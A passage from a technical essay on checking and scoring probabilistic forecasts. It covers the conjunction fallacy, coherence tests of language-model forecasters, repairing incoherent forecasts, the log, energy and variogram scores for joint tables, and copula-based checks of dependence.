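The classic evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Tversky and Kahneman described a fictitious woman, Linda, as outspoken, bright and concerned as a student with discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 students which was more probable, that she is a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy and attributed it to judging probability by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

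The students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", in which case rating the conjunction higher breaks no rule of probability. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling this out. When the option was "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the conjunction higher. When students chose which statement to bet on for $10, 56% picked the conjunction. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on a rating scale. Expertise in the subject didn't help much either. Practising physicians ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone 91% of the time, and 60 of the 62 whom the researchers asked had understood the list as intended.

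Researchers argued over the wording for decades. Ralph Hertwig held that the effect comes largely from ambiguous language, such as an "and" that readers take to join two groups of people, and that it disappears if the question asks for frequencies ("how many out of 100") instead of probabilities. He and Kahneman agreed to run a joint experiment with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman found that asking for frequencies did not by itself remove the effect with any phrasing. The effect did disappear with Hertwig's clearer phrases once they also dropped the unrelated items from the list. The two sides still interpreted the result differently. Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They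 found the effect again for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation, but no effect for another character, James. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a public list of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The error is real, but how often people make it depends heavily on the character and the question format, so 85% is not a rate to expect from forecasters in general.

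Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is more relevant to risk assessment than the Linda problem. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric means were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. For a 30% fall in US oil consumption, the means were 0.22% alone and 0.36% together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is *given* the cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both events happening.

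Nobody in Istanbul saw both questions, so a reader had little reason to take "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", and no single analyst gave contradictory numbers. But an organisation that sends the scenario to one team and the outcome to another can expect contradictory forecasts.

The Dutch-book measures are also small in the tail, even when the probabilities disagree by a large ratio. For a forecaster who gave both 0.14% and 0.47%, the certain profit is 0.0017 per unit staked, and the logarithmic measure is about 0.001, a tenth of the threshold for a violation, although the compound event has more than three times the probability of one of its parts. An organiser who checks small probabilities should therefore look at the ratio as well as the profit. Asking for the cells, such as "suspension with an invasion" and "suspension without one", is better still, because the probability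 of a suspension is then their sum and can't be lower than either.

### How often AI systems break them

Paleka and colleagues generated groups of related questions from forecasting platforms and news articles, and asked the model each question separately. They checked the answers against ten rules, including most of those in the table and the limits on a conjunction. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the complement rule on 58% of the platform questions, the conditional rule on 41% and the conjunction limits on 24%. The lower figure for conjunctions doesn't necessarily mean that the model handles them better, because the limits allow a range of probabilities and the complement rule allows only one.

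Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, some of them released in 2026, with 365,100 queries. They showed a model a stock's returns over 60 days and asked about the next day's return, one event per session. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events. A bettor could make an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked against the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's 14 probabilities coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216.

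GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were less consistent when joint events were included. For pairs of stocks, Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about combinations of ranges to the 28 questions about each stock alone. The average certain profit on the model's answers rose by 0.0024, which is more than its entire average in the basic test. Part of such a rise is automatic, because extra questions give the bettor more possible bets and can never lower the profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared two kinds of eight-question sets, one where the joint questions added up to one of the single-stock questions and one where they didn't. The linked sets allowed 0.001 more profit for two stocks and 0.002 more for two days. These differences are small and come from the model that did best on single stocks. Nobody has published the same comparison for the other models.

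Incoherence depended more on how the question was asked than on the model's randomness. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in 95% of repeated runs, so averaging five runs helped only a little. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt did far more harm, and the worst raised incoherence about tenfold. One of the most damaging was a user's note that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Asking for all 14 probabilities in one query reduced incoherence to about the level that rounding produces.

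Filbry and colleagues found the same difference between separate and joint questions. They tested three models on 30 sets of forecasting questions, ten each for complements, nested events and rewording. When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the sets. When all the questions in a set were asked in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent probabilities in 10% of the sets and Google's smaller Gemma 4 in one of the 30. The study counts any deviation as a violation, and 30 sets are few, but the gap is large. By contrast, people in the Linda experiments ranked the conjunction too high even when both statements were on one list.

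So an organiser should put related questions to an AI system together. This removes the contradictions but doesn't necessarily improve the forecasts. A model that has given a Democrat a 50% chance can get the other answer by subtraction, so an error in the first answer carries over to the second. Neither study tested long lists of joint events in one chat, where consistency would be hardest to maintain.

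Coherence can be checked before outcomes are known, so several researchers have asked whether it can stand in for accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between their models' coherence and their Brier scores. For Paleka and colleagues' conditional rule, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on news questions. For their complement rule, it was 0.60 on platform questions and −0.36 on news questions, where models that did better on complements tended to forecast worse. Paleka and colleagues add that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation. Coherence can help rank models before any questions resolve, but it is weak evidence that a particular forecast is right.

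### Repairing an incoherent forecast

The simplest fix is projection, which replaces the stated probabilities with the closest coherent ones, usually in squared distance. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate forecast to have a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Projection sets both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

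Even then, the second forecast's score improves by more than the first's worsens. This is because projecting an incoherent forecast onto the coherent set moves it closer to every point in the set, and the outcomes, written as ones and zeros, are one of those points. The total Brier score of the group therefore can't get worse, and here it falls by at least 0.005 whatever the election result. The score on a single question can still get worse, though. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that makes a related repair and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. It became more coherent on the rules they used for the repair, but not reliably on other rules, and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

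Projection in squared distance can also badly distort tail probabilities. Suppose forecaster I enters the hospital's four cells as 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.91, with an error in the last one, so that they add up to 1.10. The closest coherent forecast is 0, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.88. It gives the double failure zero probability, so the log score is infinite if a double failure happens. Dividing every cell by 1.10 instead keeps the ratios between them and leaves the double failure at 0.009.

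Yuan and colleagues wanted to repair inconsistent probabilities using the reasons behind them. For each question on ForecastBench, a language model wrote related questions about the complement, the other outcomes of a partition, and a chain of nested events. GPT-5.1 with web search then forecast each question separately and gave its reasons. A smaller model read all the forecasts and reasons in the group and revised each probability. They had trained it to achieve a good Brier score, make the probabilities coherent, and stay close to the original forecasts, with about equal weight on each goal. The test set had 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. The table shows changes relative to the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

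| Method | Brier score | Violations, complements and partitions | Violations, nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, full version | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the coherence goal | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without related questions (ten runs of the same one) | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Plain average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
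| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Only the full version does well in every column, but its gain in accuracy evidently doesn't come from coherence. The Brier score is about the same without the coherence goal, or when the model sees ten runs of one question instead of related questions. Most of the gain disappears when the model can't read the reasons. The plain average of ten forecasts is not significantly worse than the full version on the Brier score (p = 0.21). When GPT-5.1 was told to fix the contradictions using only the questions and the numbers, it removed them all but made the forecasts worse.

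The method covers complements, partitions and nested events, but not conjunctions or conditional forecasts, so it is untested on the joint tables that a risk assessor would want to repair. Until somebody tests it on such tables, it is safer to rescale the cells when they don't add up to 1, and to send any large discrepancy back to the forecaster with the conflicting numbers side by side.

### What a coherent forecaster can still get wrong

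Coherent forecasts can be wrong by any amount. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the complement and rewording checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150%, and who is perfectly coherent on any set of events. Training a model only for coherence could therefore reward it for being consistently wrong.

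For rare events, the rules allow very different joint probabilities. If two events each have a probability of 1%, the chance that both happen can be anything from 0 to 1%. Independence would give 0.01%, so a coherent forecast can be a hundred times that figure, or zero.

Forecasters I and D are both coherent. A forecaster who gives each failure a 10% probability can coherently give the double failure any probability from 0 to 10%, so the hospital's planner can't use these checks to choose between the two.

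## Scoring a joint forecast with the log score

An organiser can use the outcomes of real storms to tell forecasters I and D apart if each storm is scored against the whole table. The log score works as it does for a single question, except that it uses the probability the forecaster gave to the cell that occurred. If the grid fails and the generator holds, I's score is −ln 0.09 = 2.408 and D's is −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so I does better in that storm.

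### The scores of I and D

| What happens in the storm | I's score | D's score | D's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both supplies fail | 4.605 | 2.996 | 1.609 |
| Only the grid fails | 2.408 | 2.996 | −0.588 |
| Only the generator fails | 2.408 | 2.996 | −0.588 |
| Neither fails | 0.211 | 0.163 | 0.048 |

After a double failure, D's score is better than I's by ln 5, because D gave that cell five times the probability that I did. I scores better whenever exactly one supply fails. In the usual case, when both hold, the two scores are almost equal.

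Suppose D's table is true. Each forecaster's expected score is then the sum of the four cell scores, weighted by D's probabilities:

- I: 0.05 × 4.605 + 2 × 0.05 × 2.408 + 0.85 × 0.211 = 0.230 + 0.241 + 0.179 = 0.650
- D: 3 × 0.05 × 2.996 + 0.85 × 0.163 = 0.449 + 0.138 = 0.588 (before rounding the parts)

D leads by 0.063 per storm on average. If I's table is true instead, I's expected score is still 0.650 and D's is 0.701, so I leads by 0.051. I treats the failures as independent, so I's score is the sum of the two separate log scores. Its expected value is the same in both cases because each failure has a probability of 0.10 in either table.

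D also has the better Brier score on the question "do both fail?", by (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016. This gap and the 0.063 are in different units, so it makes more sense to compare them after dividing each by its standard deviation from storm to storm. On that question, the ratio is 0.09 for the Brier score and 0.11 for the log score. It is 0.16 for the log score on all four cells. An organiser who scores the full table with the log score therefore needs about a third as many storms to detect D's advantage as one who uses the Brier score on "do both fail?".

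### Splitting off the dependence

A chain of conditional forecasts multiplies probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. If *a* is what happened to the grid and *b* is what happened to the generator, then

−ln P(*a* and *b*) = −ln P(*a*) − ln P(*b* given *a*).

By the chain rule, the joint score is the score for A plus the score for B given A. After a double failure, D's score is 2.303 for the grid plus −ln 0.5 = 0.693 for the generator, while I's score is 2.303 for each. The rule extends to any number of events. If the evacuation road closes too, and D gave that a 60% chance after a double failure, D's score rises by −ln 0.6 = 0.511.

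Forecasts I and D always get the same score for the grid, so they differ only in their score for the generator given the grid. If D is right, it leads by 0.511 on average when the grid fails and by only 0.013 when the grid holds. Since the grid fails in one storm out of ten, D's average lead per storm is 0.1 × 0.511 + 0.9 × 0.013 = 0.063, and about four fifths of it comes from the storms in which the grid fails. A planner who can ask only for the generator's chance of failing *given* a grid failure therefore loses little of the evidence, though most storms then produce no score.

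The score for B given A is not a pure measure of dependence, because it also reflects how well the forecaster knows generators. Subtracting the separate score for B fixes this:

−ln P(*a* and *b*) = −ln P(*a*) − ln P(*b*) − ln [P(*a* and *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))].

The last term is the dependence part. For continuous quantities, the ratio in the brackets is the copula density. The term is always zero for I. For D, it is −1.609 after a double failure, 0.588 after a single failure and −0.048 when nothing fails. An organiser can therefore report three numbers per forecaster, and see whether somebody lost points by misjudging the grid, the generator or the link between them. Squared errors don't add up like this. After a double failure, D's squared error is 0.81 for the grid and 0.25 for the generator given the grid, but 0.90 for the two together.

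### What the expected gap measures

Write *pₖ* for the true probability of cell *k* and *fₖ* for the forecast. The expected log score is

−Σ *pₖ* ln *fₖ* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ* + Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*fₖ*).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true table, which is the expected loss even for a forecaster who knew that table. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth. For a single yes/no event, this divergence is the distance McCaslin and colleagues used to rate their questions.

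The divergence can't be negative. Because ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, the sum Σ *pₖ* ln(*fₖ*/*pₖ*) over the cells that can happen is at most Σ (*fₖ* − *pₖ*) over the same cells. That second sum is at most zero, because the true probabilities of those cells add up to 1 and the forecast probabilities add up to at most 1. The divergence is zero only if the forecast matches the truth in every cell. This proves that the log score is proper for a joint table of any size. In the hospital example, the entropy of D's table is 0.588, and the divergence of I's table from it is 0.063, which is the gap already found. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024), Good knew of this link to information theory when he proposed the score.

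We can't calculate the divergence of a real forecast because we don't know the true table. Wen and colleagues point out that we can still rank forecasters. The entropy is the same for every forecaster, so the difference between two forecasters' average log scores estimates the difference between their divergences.

They also prove that, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a planner who chooses the best action according to the forecast gives up at most √(2 × divergence) in expected payoff. This guarantee holds for any decision about the forecast events, which is a good argument for using the score, but it is loose. The hospital's payoffs span 100 million, so a divergence of 0.063 guarantees only that following I loses no more than about 35 million, while the actual loss is 3 million. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 million would require a divergence under 0.00005. A good log score therefore gives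 only weak assurance about a decision that depends on a single rare cell.

### Why several outcomes at once separate models

The chain rule also explains how a joint score can separate machine-learning models whose marginal scores are equal. Suppose that the second of Wen and colleagues' two coin-tossing agents is right that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Both agents then have an expected log score of 0.637 for one toss. For ten tosses, the first agent's expected score is 6.37, because its forecast never changes and each toss adds 0.637. The second agent's is still 0.637, because it predicts the other nine tosses with certainty once it has seen the first. A marginal score includes only the first term of the chain rule, and the later terms measure how well a model uses one outcome to predict another.

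This can matter even to someone who acts on only one outcome at a time. Wen and colleagues describe a choice among *K* options that each pay 1 or nothing. All but one pay half the time. The last pays either always or never, with equal probability. Each option has a 50% chance of paying on the next try, so the marginal forecasts are identical. But a single try of the last option settles whether it is the best one, and only a joint forecast of repeated tries shows this. An agent with only the marginals has to search for the last option, which takes a number of tries proportional to *K*.

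Osband, Wen and colleagues (*The Neural Testbed*, 2021) looked for the same effect in neural networks. They generated artificial classification problems with two possible answers, so that they knew the true probabilities, and trained seven kinds of model on them. The models' average divergence from the true probabilities ranged from 0.122 to 0.130 on one outcome, and from 0.947 to 1.375 on ten outcomes at once.

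If a model treats outcomes as independent, its divergence on ten outcomes is ten times its divergence on one, or about 1.3 here. A plain network was close to that, at 1.367, and so were three popular methods that are supposed to represent uncertainty, including averaging several networks. Adding a fixed random function to each network in the average makes the networks disagree more where there is little data. This hardly changed the divergence for one outcome (0.129 instead of 0.128) but lowered it for ten from 1.356 to 1.015. When the researchers used the models to make decisions like the choice among *K* options, success correlated strongly with the joint score but not significantly with the marginal one.

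Not everybody had found joint log scores so informative. Wen and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Wang and others, which held that in practice marginal scores almost entirely determine joint ones, and proposed a measure based on correlations instead. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* largely reconciles the two positions. It gives the example of a bag of many different coins. If ten tosses come from coins drawn at random, hardly any coin is tossed twice, so the score gives a model almost no credit for capturing how tosses of the same coin are linked. Something similar happens when a model has many inputs. In one standard kind of model with five or more inputs, even scoring 10,000 outcomes at once didn't bring the best possible forecaster's divergence down to half that of a forecaster that always says 50%. The paper's remedy is to pick two cases at random and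 draw all ten outcomes from those two. Ten outcomes were then enough to separate the forecasters.

The same reasoning applies when an organiser chooses joint questions. A question about two unrelated events, such as a stock-market record and a World Cup win, mostly scores the two marginal forecasts again. Forecasters like I and D differ on pairs that share a possible cause, such as the failure of two power supplies in the same flood.

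### When the forecast says zero

The log score is infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to the cell that occurs. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) give an example from astronomy in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. They scored four institutions' forecasts for 2016 and 2017 of whether the Sun would produce a flare of class C1.0 or stronger within a day. This threshold includes small flares.

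| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.449 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.515 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | infinite |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.587 |

The Korean forecast beats the Dublin one on the Brier score but comes last on the log score. A single day is enough to cause this if the forecaster gave zero probability to what happened, because the log score's penalty is then infinite. The game theorist Reinhard Selten called this property "unacceptable", but whether it is depends on what the forecaster meant by zero. If they meant that the outcome was impossible, its occurrence refutes the forecast. If they rounded down from 0.4%, an infinite penalty is absurd.

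Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the problem, in which one outcome dominates an average. Suppose forecaster N gives the double failure one chance in a million, each single failure about 10%, and no failure 80%. In 99 storms, the grid alone fails nine times, the generator alone fails nine times, and they never fail together. N's total score is 59.5 and I's is 60.4, so N is ahead. In the hundredth storm both fail, which adds 13.8 to N's score and 4.6 to I's, and N is now well behind, at 73.3 to 65.0.

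One storm out of a hundred reversed the ranking, and there is a good argument that it should have. A difference in total log scores is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Here it is 8.3, so the hundred storms are about 4,100 times as probable under I's table as under N's. But wrongly recording one storm as a double failure would have lowered N's score by the same amount. Organisers who use the log score should check any outcome that produces a very large score, and report how much of each average comes from the largest one.

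### Floors, residual mass and caps

There are three common ways to prevent infinite scores, and they differ in whether honesty remains the forecaster's best policy.

A **floor** replaces any forecast below some minimum with that minimum. On a single yes/no question, a 1% floor for both outcomes treats forecasts below 1% as 1% and forecasts above 99% as 99%. The score remains proper, because no forecaster can do better than by stating their belief. It is no longer strictly proper, because other forecasts can do equally well, as when someone who believes 0.3% says zero.

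The work of Dimitriadis and colleagues helps show what a floor removes from a score. Every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted sum of simple scores, one for each probability at which some planner would start to act. The Brier score weights all these thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold *t* in proportion to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so 1% counts about 25 times as much as 50%. A floor of 1% removes the thresholds below 1% and above 99% and doesn't affect the others. The hospital's threshold is 2%, since protection costs 2 million against a loss of 100 million, so a 1% floor is harmless there. A floor of 5% would raise I's probability for the double failure almost to D's and remove the hospital's 2% threshold.

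In a joint table, the organiser must also rescale the cells to add up to 1, which makes the score slightly improper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the double failure has a 0.1% probability, each single failure 5%, and no failure 89.9%. Under a 1% floor with rescaling, this forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting zero for the double failure and slightly raising the other cells. The expected gain is only 0.000009, too small to influence most forecasters.

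**Residual mass** is the probability a forecaster sets aside for the chance that their whole analysis is wrong. A forecaster who reserves 1% and spreads it evenly over the four cells gives every cell at least 0.25%, so the penalty for any storm is at most 6.0. The log score itself is unchanged, so it stays strictly proper, and the forecaster has only stated a more careful belief. With ten events, an even spread gives each of the 1,024 cells about one chance in 100,000 and puts most of the reserve on far-fetched combinations, so it is better to spread the reserve according to base rates. A list of scenarios that doesn't cover every possibility needs a separate cell for "none of these".

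If the organiser mixes the same 1% into everybody's table, the score is no longer proper, because forecasters can adjust their reports for it in advance. A forecaster who believes I's 1% for the double failure would report 0.76%, so that the mixture comes out at 1%. Reporting I's table honestly loses only 0.0003 per storm, compared with the gap of 0.051 between I and D when I is right.

A cap limits the score without changing the forecast, and it does the most harm. Suppose the cap is 4.6, the score when an event forecast at 1% happens. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 2% chance expects a score of 0.098 by reporting 2%. Reporting zero gives an expected score of 0.02 × 4.6 = 0.092, which is better, because the penalty is capped if the event happens and the score is perfect if it doesn't. Forecasters do better by reporting zero for any belief up to about 2.7%, well above the 1%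 at which the cap seems to start. The same arithmetic applies to a cell in a joint table, so a cap rewards forecasters for giving zero probability to the rare outcomes that a risk assessor asks about.

The organiser could also switch to the quadratic or spherical score, both listed by Pic and colleagues. Both scores allow zeros and are strictly proper. The quadratic score for a joint table adds up the squared error over all the cells, as Brier's original formula did, and gives D a lead of 4 × 0.04² = 0.0064 over I if D is right. But it has no chain rule, and it is insensitive to small probabilities, which was the reason for leaving squared error. The simplest policy is to refuse zeros when forecasters enter their tables, ask them to state their own residual mass, and apply the log score unchanged.

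### Forecasts that come as simulated futures

Many joint forecasts are lists of simulated futures, which can miss a possible outcome by chance. If no run includes the double failure, counting runs gives it a probability of zero, and the log score is infinite if it occurs.

For continuous quantities such as wind speeds or prices, the log score uses the probability density at the observed values, which the organiser has to estimate by smoothing the simulated points. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that this is fragile because the score can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing when the outcome falls in the tail of the simulation. The problem is worse with several quantities at once. If the simulator contains a formula for the probabilities, they recommend using it. In the earlier flood network, each run first draws "flood"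 or "no flood", and the probability that both supplies fail is 0.49 with a flood and about 0.001 without one. Averaging these probabilities over the runs, instead of counting double failures, gives an estimate that is never zero.

Where no such formula exists, forecasters mostly use two other scores. Write **X** for a simulated future, a list of values for all the quantities, and **y** for what happened. The energy score is

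E‖**X** − **y**‖ − ½ E‖**X** − **X′**‖,

where E stands for the average over the simulated futures, **X′** is a second future drawn independently, and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. The first part is the average distance from the simulated futures to the outcome. The second part credits the forecast for its spread, so that bunching all the futures together doesn't pay. The energy score is strictly proper.

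The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, looks at differences between pairs of quantities:

Σᵢⱼ *wᵢⱼ* (|*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*|^*p* − E|*Xᵢ* − *Xⱼ*|^*p*)².

The weights *wᵢⱼ* let the organiser emphasise some pairs, and the power *p* is usually 0.5 or 1. The score is proper but not strictly proper. A forecast that is too high by the same amount everywhere gets the same score as a correct one, because the differences don't change.

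Both scores give odd results on the hospital's table. With 1 for a failure and 0 for none, the difference between the supplies is 1 if exactly one fails and 0 otherwise. The variogram score is then twice the Brier score for the event that exactly one supply fails, which has probability 18% under I and 10% under D. It favours D, but it would give the same score to a forecast that swapped D's probabilities for "both fail" and "neither fails". The energy score would distinguish these two forecasts, but it gives D the same tiny lead over I, 0.0066, after a double failure as after a storm in which nothing fails. The log score gives D a lead of 1.609 after a double failure.

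### How well these scores detect wrong dependence

Researchers disagree about the energy score. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, using eight forecasting models fitted to daily data on eight exchange rates, eight US interest rates and eight commodity indices. They treated one model as the truth, drew 5,000 outcomes for the next day from it, and scored all eight models on them. They repeated this with each model as the truth, at the start of every quarter for 12 to 20 years.

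The error rate here is the share of single outcomes on which a wrong model scores better than the true one. Guessing would give 50%. The rates below are for a true model whose volatilities and correlations both change from day to day.

| Score | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Variogram, *p* = 0.5 | 31–32% |
| Variogram, *p* = 1 | 39–42% |
| Energy | 39–42% |
| Variogram, *p* = 2 | 50–54% |

Averaging over many outcomes lowers these rates. With 5,000 outcomes, all the scores except the variogram score with *p* = 2 ranked the true model first almost every time. With 100, they still sometimes ranked a wrong model above the true one, especially a model that differed from the true one only in holding correlations constant. Alexander and colleagues favour the variogram score with *p* = 0.5. Most of their wrong models had the wrong distributions for the individual quantities as well as the wrong dependence,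 so the error rates don't show how well the scores detect wrong dependence alone.

Alexander and colleagues also criticise the energy score because its value changes so little from one model to another. Even the worst model's score was only 25% above the true model's, compared with more than 200% for the variogram score with *p* = 0.5. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk (2019) think a difference in scores should instead be judged against its random variation. In their simulations, the energy score detected wrong dependence about as well as the other scores. The hospital example supports their principle. If D is right, I's expected energy score is only 1.2% worse than D's, but the gap divided by its standard deviation is 0.13, not far below the log score's 0.16.

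Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, also compare score differences with their random variation, and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They built 19 kinds of forecast error for systems of 16 to 4,096 quantities, and sized each error so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes, with a 5% false alarm rate. Then they measured how often other scores detected the same errors. The table gives averages over systems of different sizes, using the best number of simulated futures for each. The last column is for the continuous ranked probability score, which grades each quantity separately and adds up the squared error over every possible threshold.

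| Error in the forecast | Log | Energy | Variogram | Each quantity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong average for every quantity | 80% | 83% | 10% | 84% |
| All quantities correlated, forecast has no correlation | 80% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| Quantities correlated in pairs, forecast has no correlation | 80% | 11% | 21% | 8% |
| No correlation, forecast correlates all quantities | 80% | 18% | 11% | 9% |
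| Outcomes form two clusters, forecast has one | 80% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

The energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to detect a missing correlation as well as the log score does with 30. The test is deliberately hard because it uses a correlation that the log score detects 80% of the time, which is only about 0.2 with 16 quantities and about 0.001 with 4,096. As the correlations were made larger, the energy and variogram scores eventually detected them every time, and the variogram score did so at smaller correlations. This is also a likely reason why the studies disagree, since every multivariate score performs well in a simulation with strong dependence.

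A more realistic test modeled the output of a network of solar power plants, with 9,864 quantities, 30 outcomes and only 100 simulated futures. Removing all correlations from the forecast cut a simulated electricity seller's profit by 2.3%. The energy and variogram scores detected this error every time, but the score for separate quantities did no better than chance. Adding a small constant to every quantity cut the profit by 5.1%. The score for separate quantities detected this error every time, the energy score 19% of the time and the variogram score 5% of the time. The log score detected both errors every time.

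An organiser who can get probabilities or densities should therefore use the log score, and one who has only simulated futures should combine the variogram score with a score for the separate quantities. Neither study tested rare yes/no events, where a simulation contains few examples of the combination of outcomes that matters and the scores are likely to do worse. More evaluation data would help in any case. Marcotte and colleagues note that a widely used electricity dataset covers 5,790 points in time, but researchers typically use only seven of them to evaluate their forecasts.

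## Testing the forecast dependence with copulas

A total score can show that one joint forecast beats another without showing whether either has the links right. To look at the links alone, the organiser has to take out the individual distributions. A theorem that Abe Sklar proved in 1959 makes this possible. It states that any joint distribution consists of its marginal distributions plus a copula, and the copula contains everything about how the quantities move together. For two continuous quantities, as Ruppert (2011), in *Copulas*, sets out, the joint density is

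*f*(*x*, *y*) = *f*₁(*x*) × *f*₂(*y*) × *c*(*F*₁(*x*), *F*₂(*y*)).

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the marginal densities, *F*₁(*x*) is the probability that the first quantity is at most *x*, and *c* is the copula density. If the quantities are independent, *c* is 1 everywhere. Where *c* is 2, the pair of values is twice as likely as under independence.

### Putting every outcome on the same scale

Suppose a forecaster gives a storm's top wind speed a normal distribution with a mean of 25 metres per second and a standard deviation of 5, and gives the flood level a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 metres and a standard deviation of 0.4. The storm then brings 31 metres per second and 1.6 metres of water. The probability integral transform replaces each outcome with the forecast probability of a value no higher, which turns these two outcomes into the pair (0.88, 0.93).

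If the forecasts for one quantity are right, its transformed values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many storms. A hump in the middle of their histogram means the forecast ranges are too wide, a U shape means they are too narrow, and a slope means the forecasts are too high or too low on average.

The copula check plots the pairs as points in a square. If the forecaster said that wind and flood are independent, the points should fill the square evenly, with a quarter of them in the corner where both values exceed 0.5. If the forecaster gave a correlation of 0.5, under either of the copulas described below, a third of them should be there. Both histograms can be flat while the points form the wrong pattern, as in an example from *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues, 2026).

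### Two copulas with the same correlation

A Gaussian copula describes the dependence in a set of normally distributed quantities. Dividing all of these quantities by the same random number gives a set whose dependence is described by a t copula. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) starts from this construction. When the random number is close to zero, all the quantities become extreme at once. A parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how often this happens, and with many degrees of freedom the t copula approaches the Gaussian.

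The difference is in the tails. The coefficient of tail dependence is the probability that one quantity is extreme given that the other is, in the limit as "extreme" gets ever rarer. For any Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1, it is zero. For a t copula with correlation ρ and ν degrees of freedom, Ruppert gives

λ = 2 × *T*(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where *T* is the cumulative distribution function of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4 degrees of freedom, the term in brackets is −1.29 and λ is 0.253.

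| Correlation 0.5 | Independence | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 1-in-100 events coincide | 0.0001 | 0.00129 | 0.00288 |
| Chance of one 1-in-100 event given the other | 1% | 12.9% | 28.8% |
| Chance of one 1-in-1,000 event given the other | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% |

The t copula makes the coincidence 2.2 times as likely as the Gaussian copula does and 29 times as likely as independence. But the two copulas match in the middle of the distribution, where most of the data are. Ten years of daily data, about 2,500 days, would contain an average of 3.2 coincidences of 1-in-100 lows under the Gaussian copula and 7.2 under the t copula. That difference is just about enough to tell the copulas apart, but few forecasting questions have 2,500 observed outcomes.

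### Which error each check reveals

| Check | What it reveals | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of one quantity's transformed values | Bias, or ranges that are too wide or too narrow | Everything about the links |
| Copula log score | Which of two forecasters has the better dependence, if their marginals are right | Whether the better one is any good |
| Rosenblatt transform | Outcomes that are surprising given the other outcomes | Whether the marginals or the links are to blame |
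| Multivariate rank histogram | The kind of error, if the organiser picks a suitable summary | Errors that don't affect that summary |

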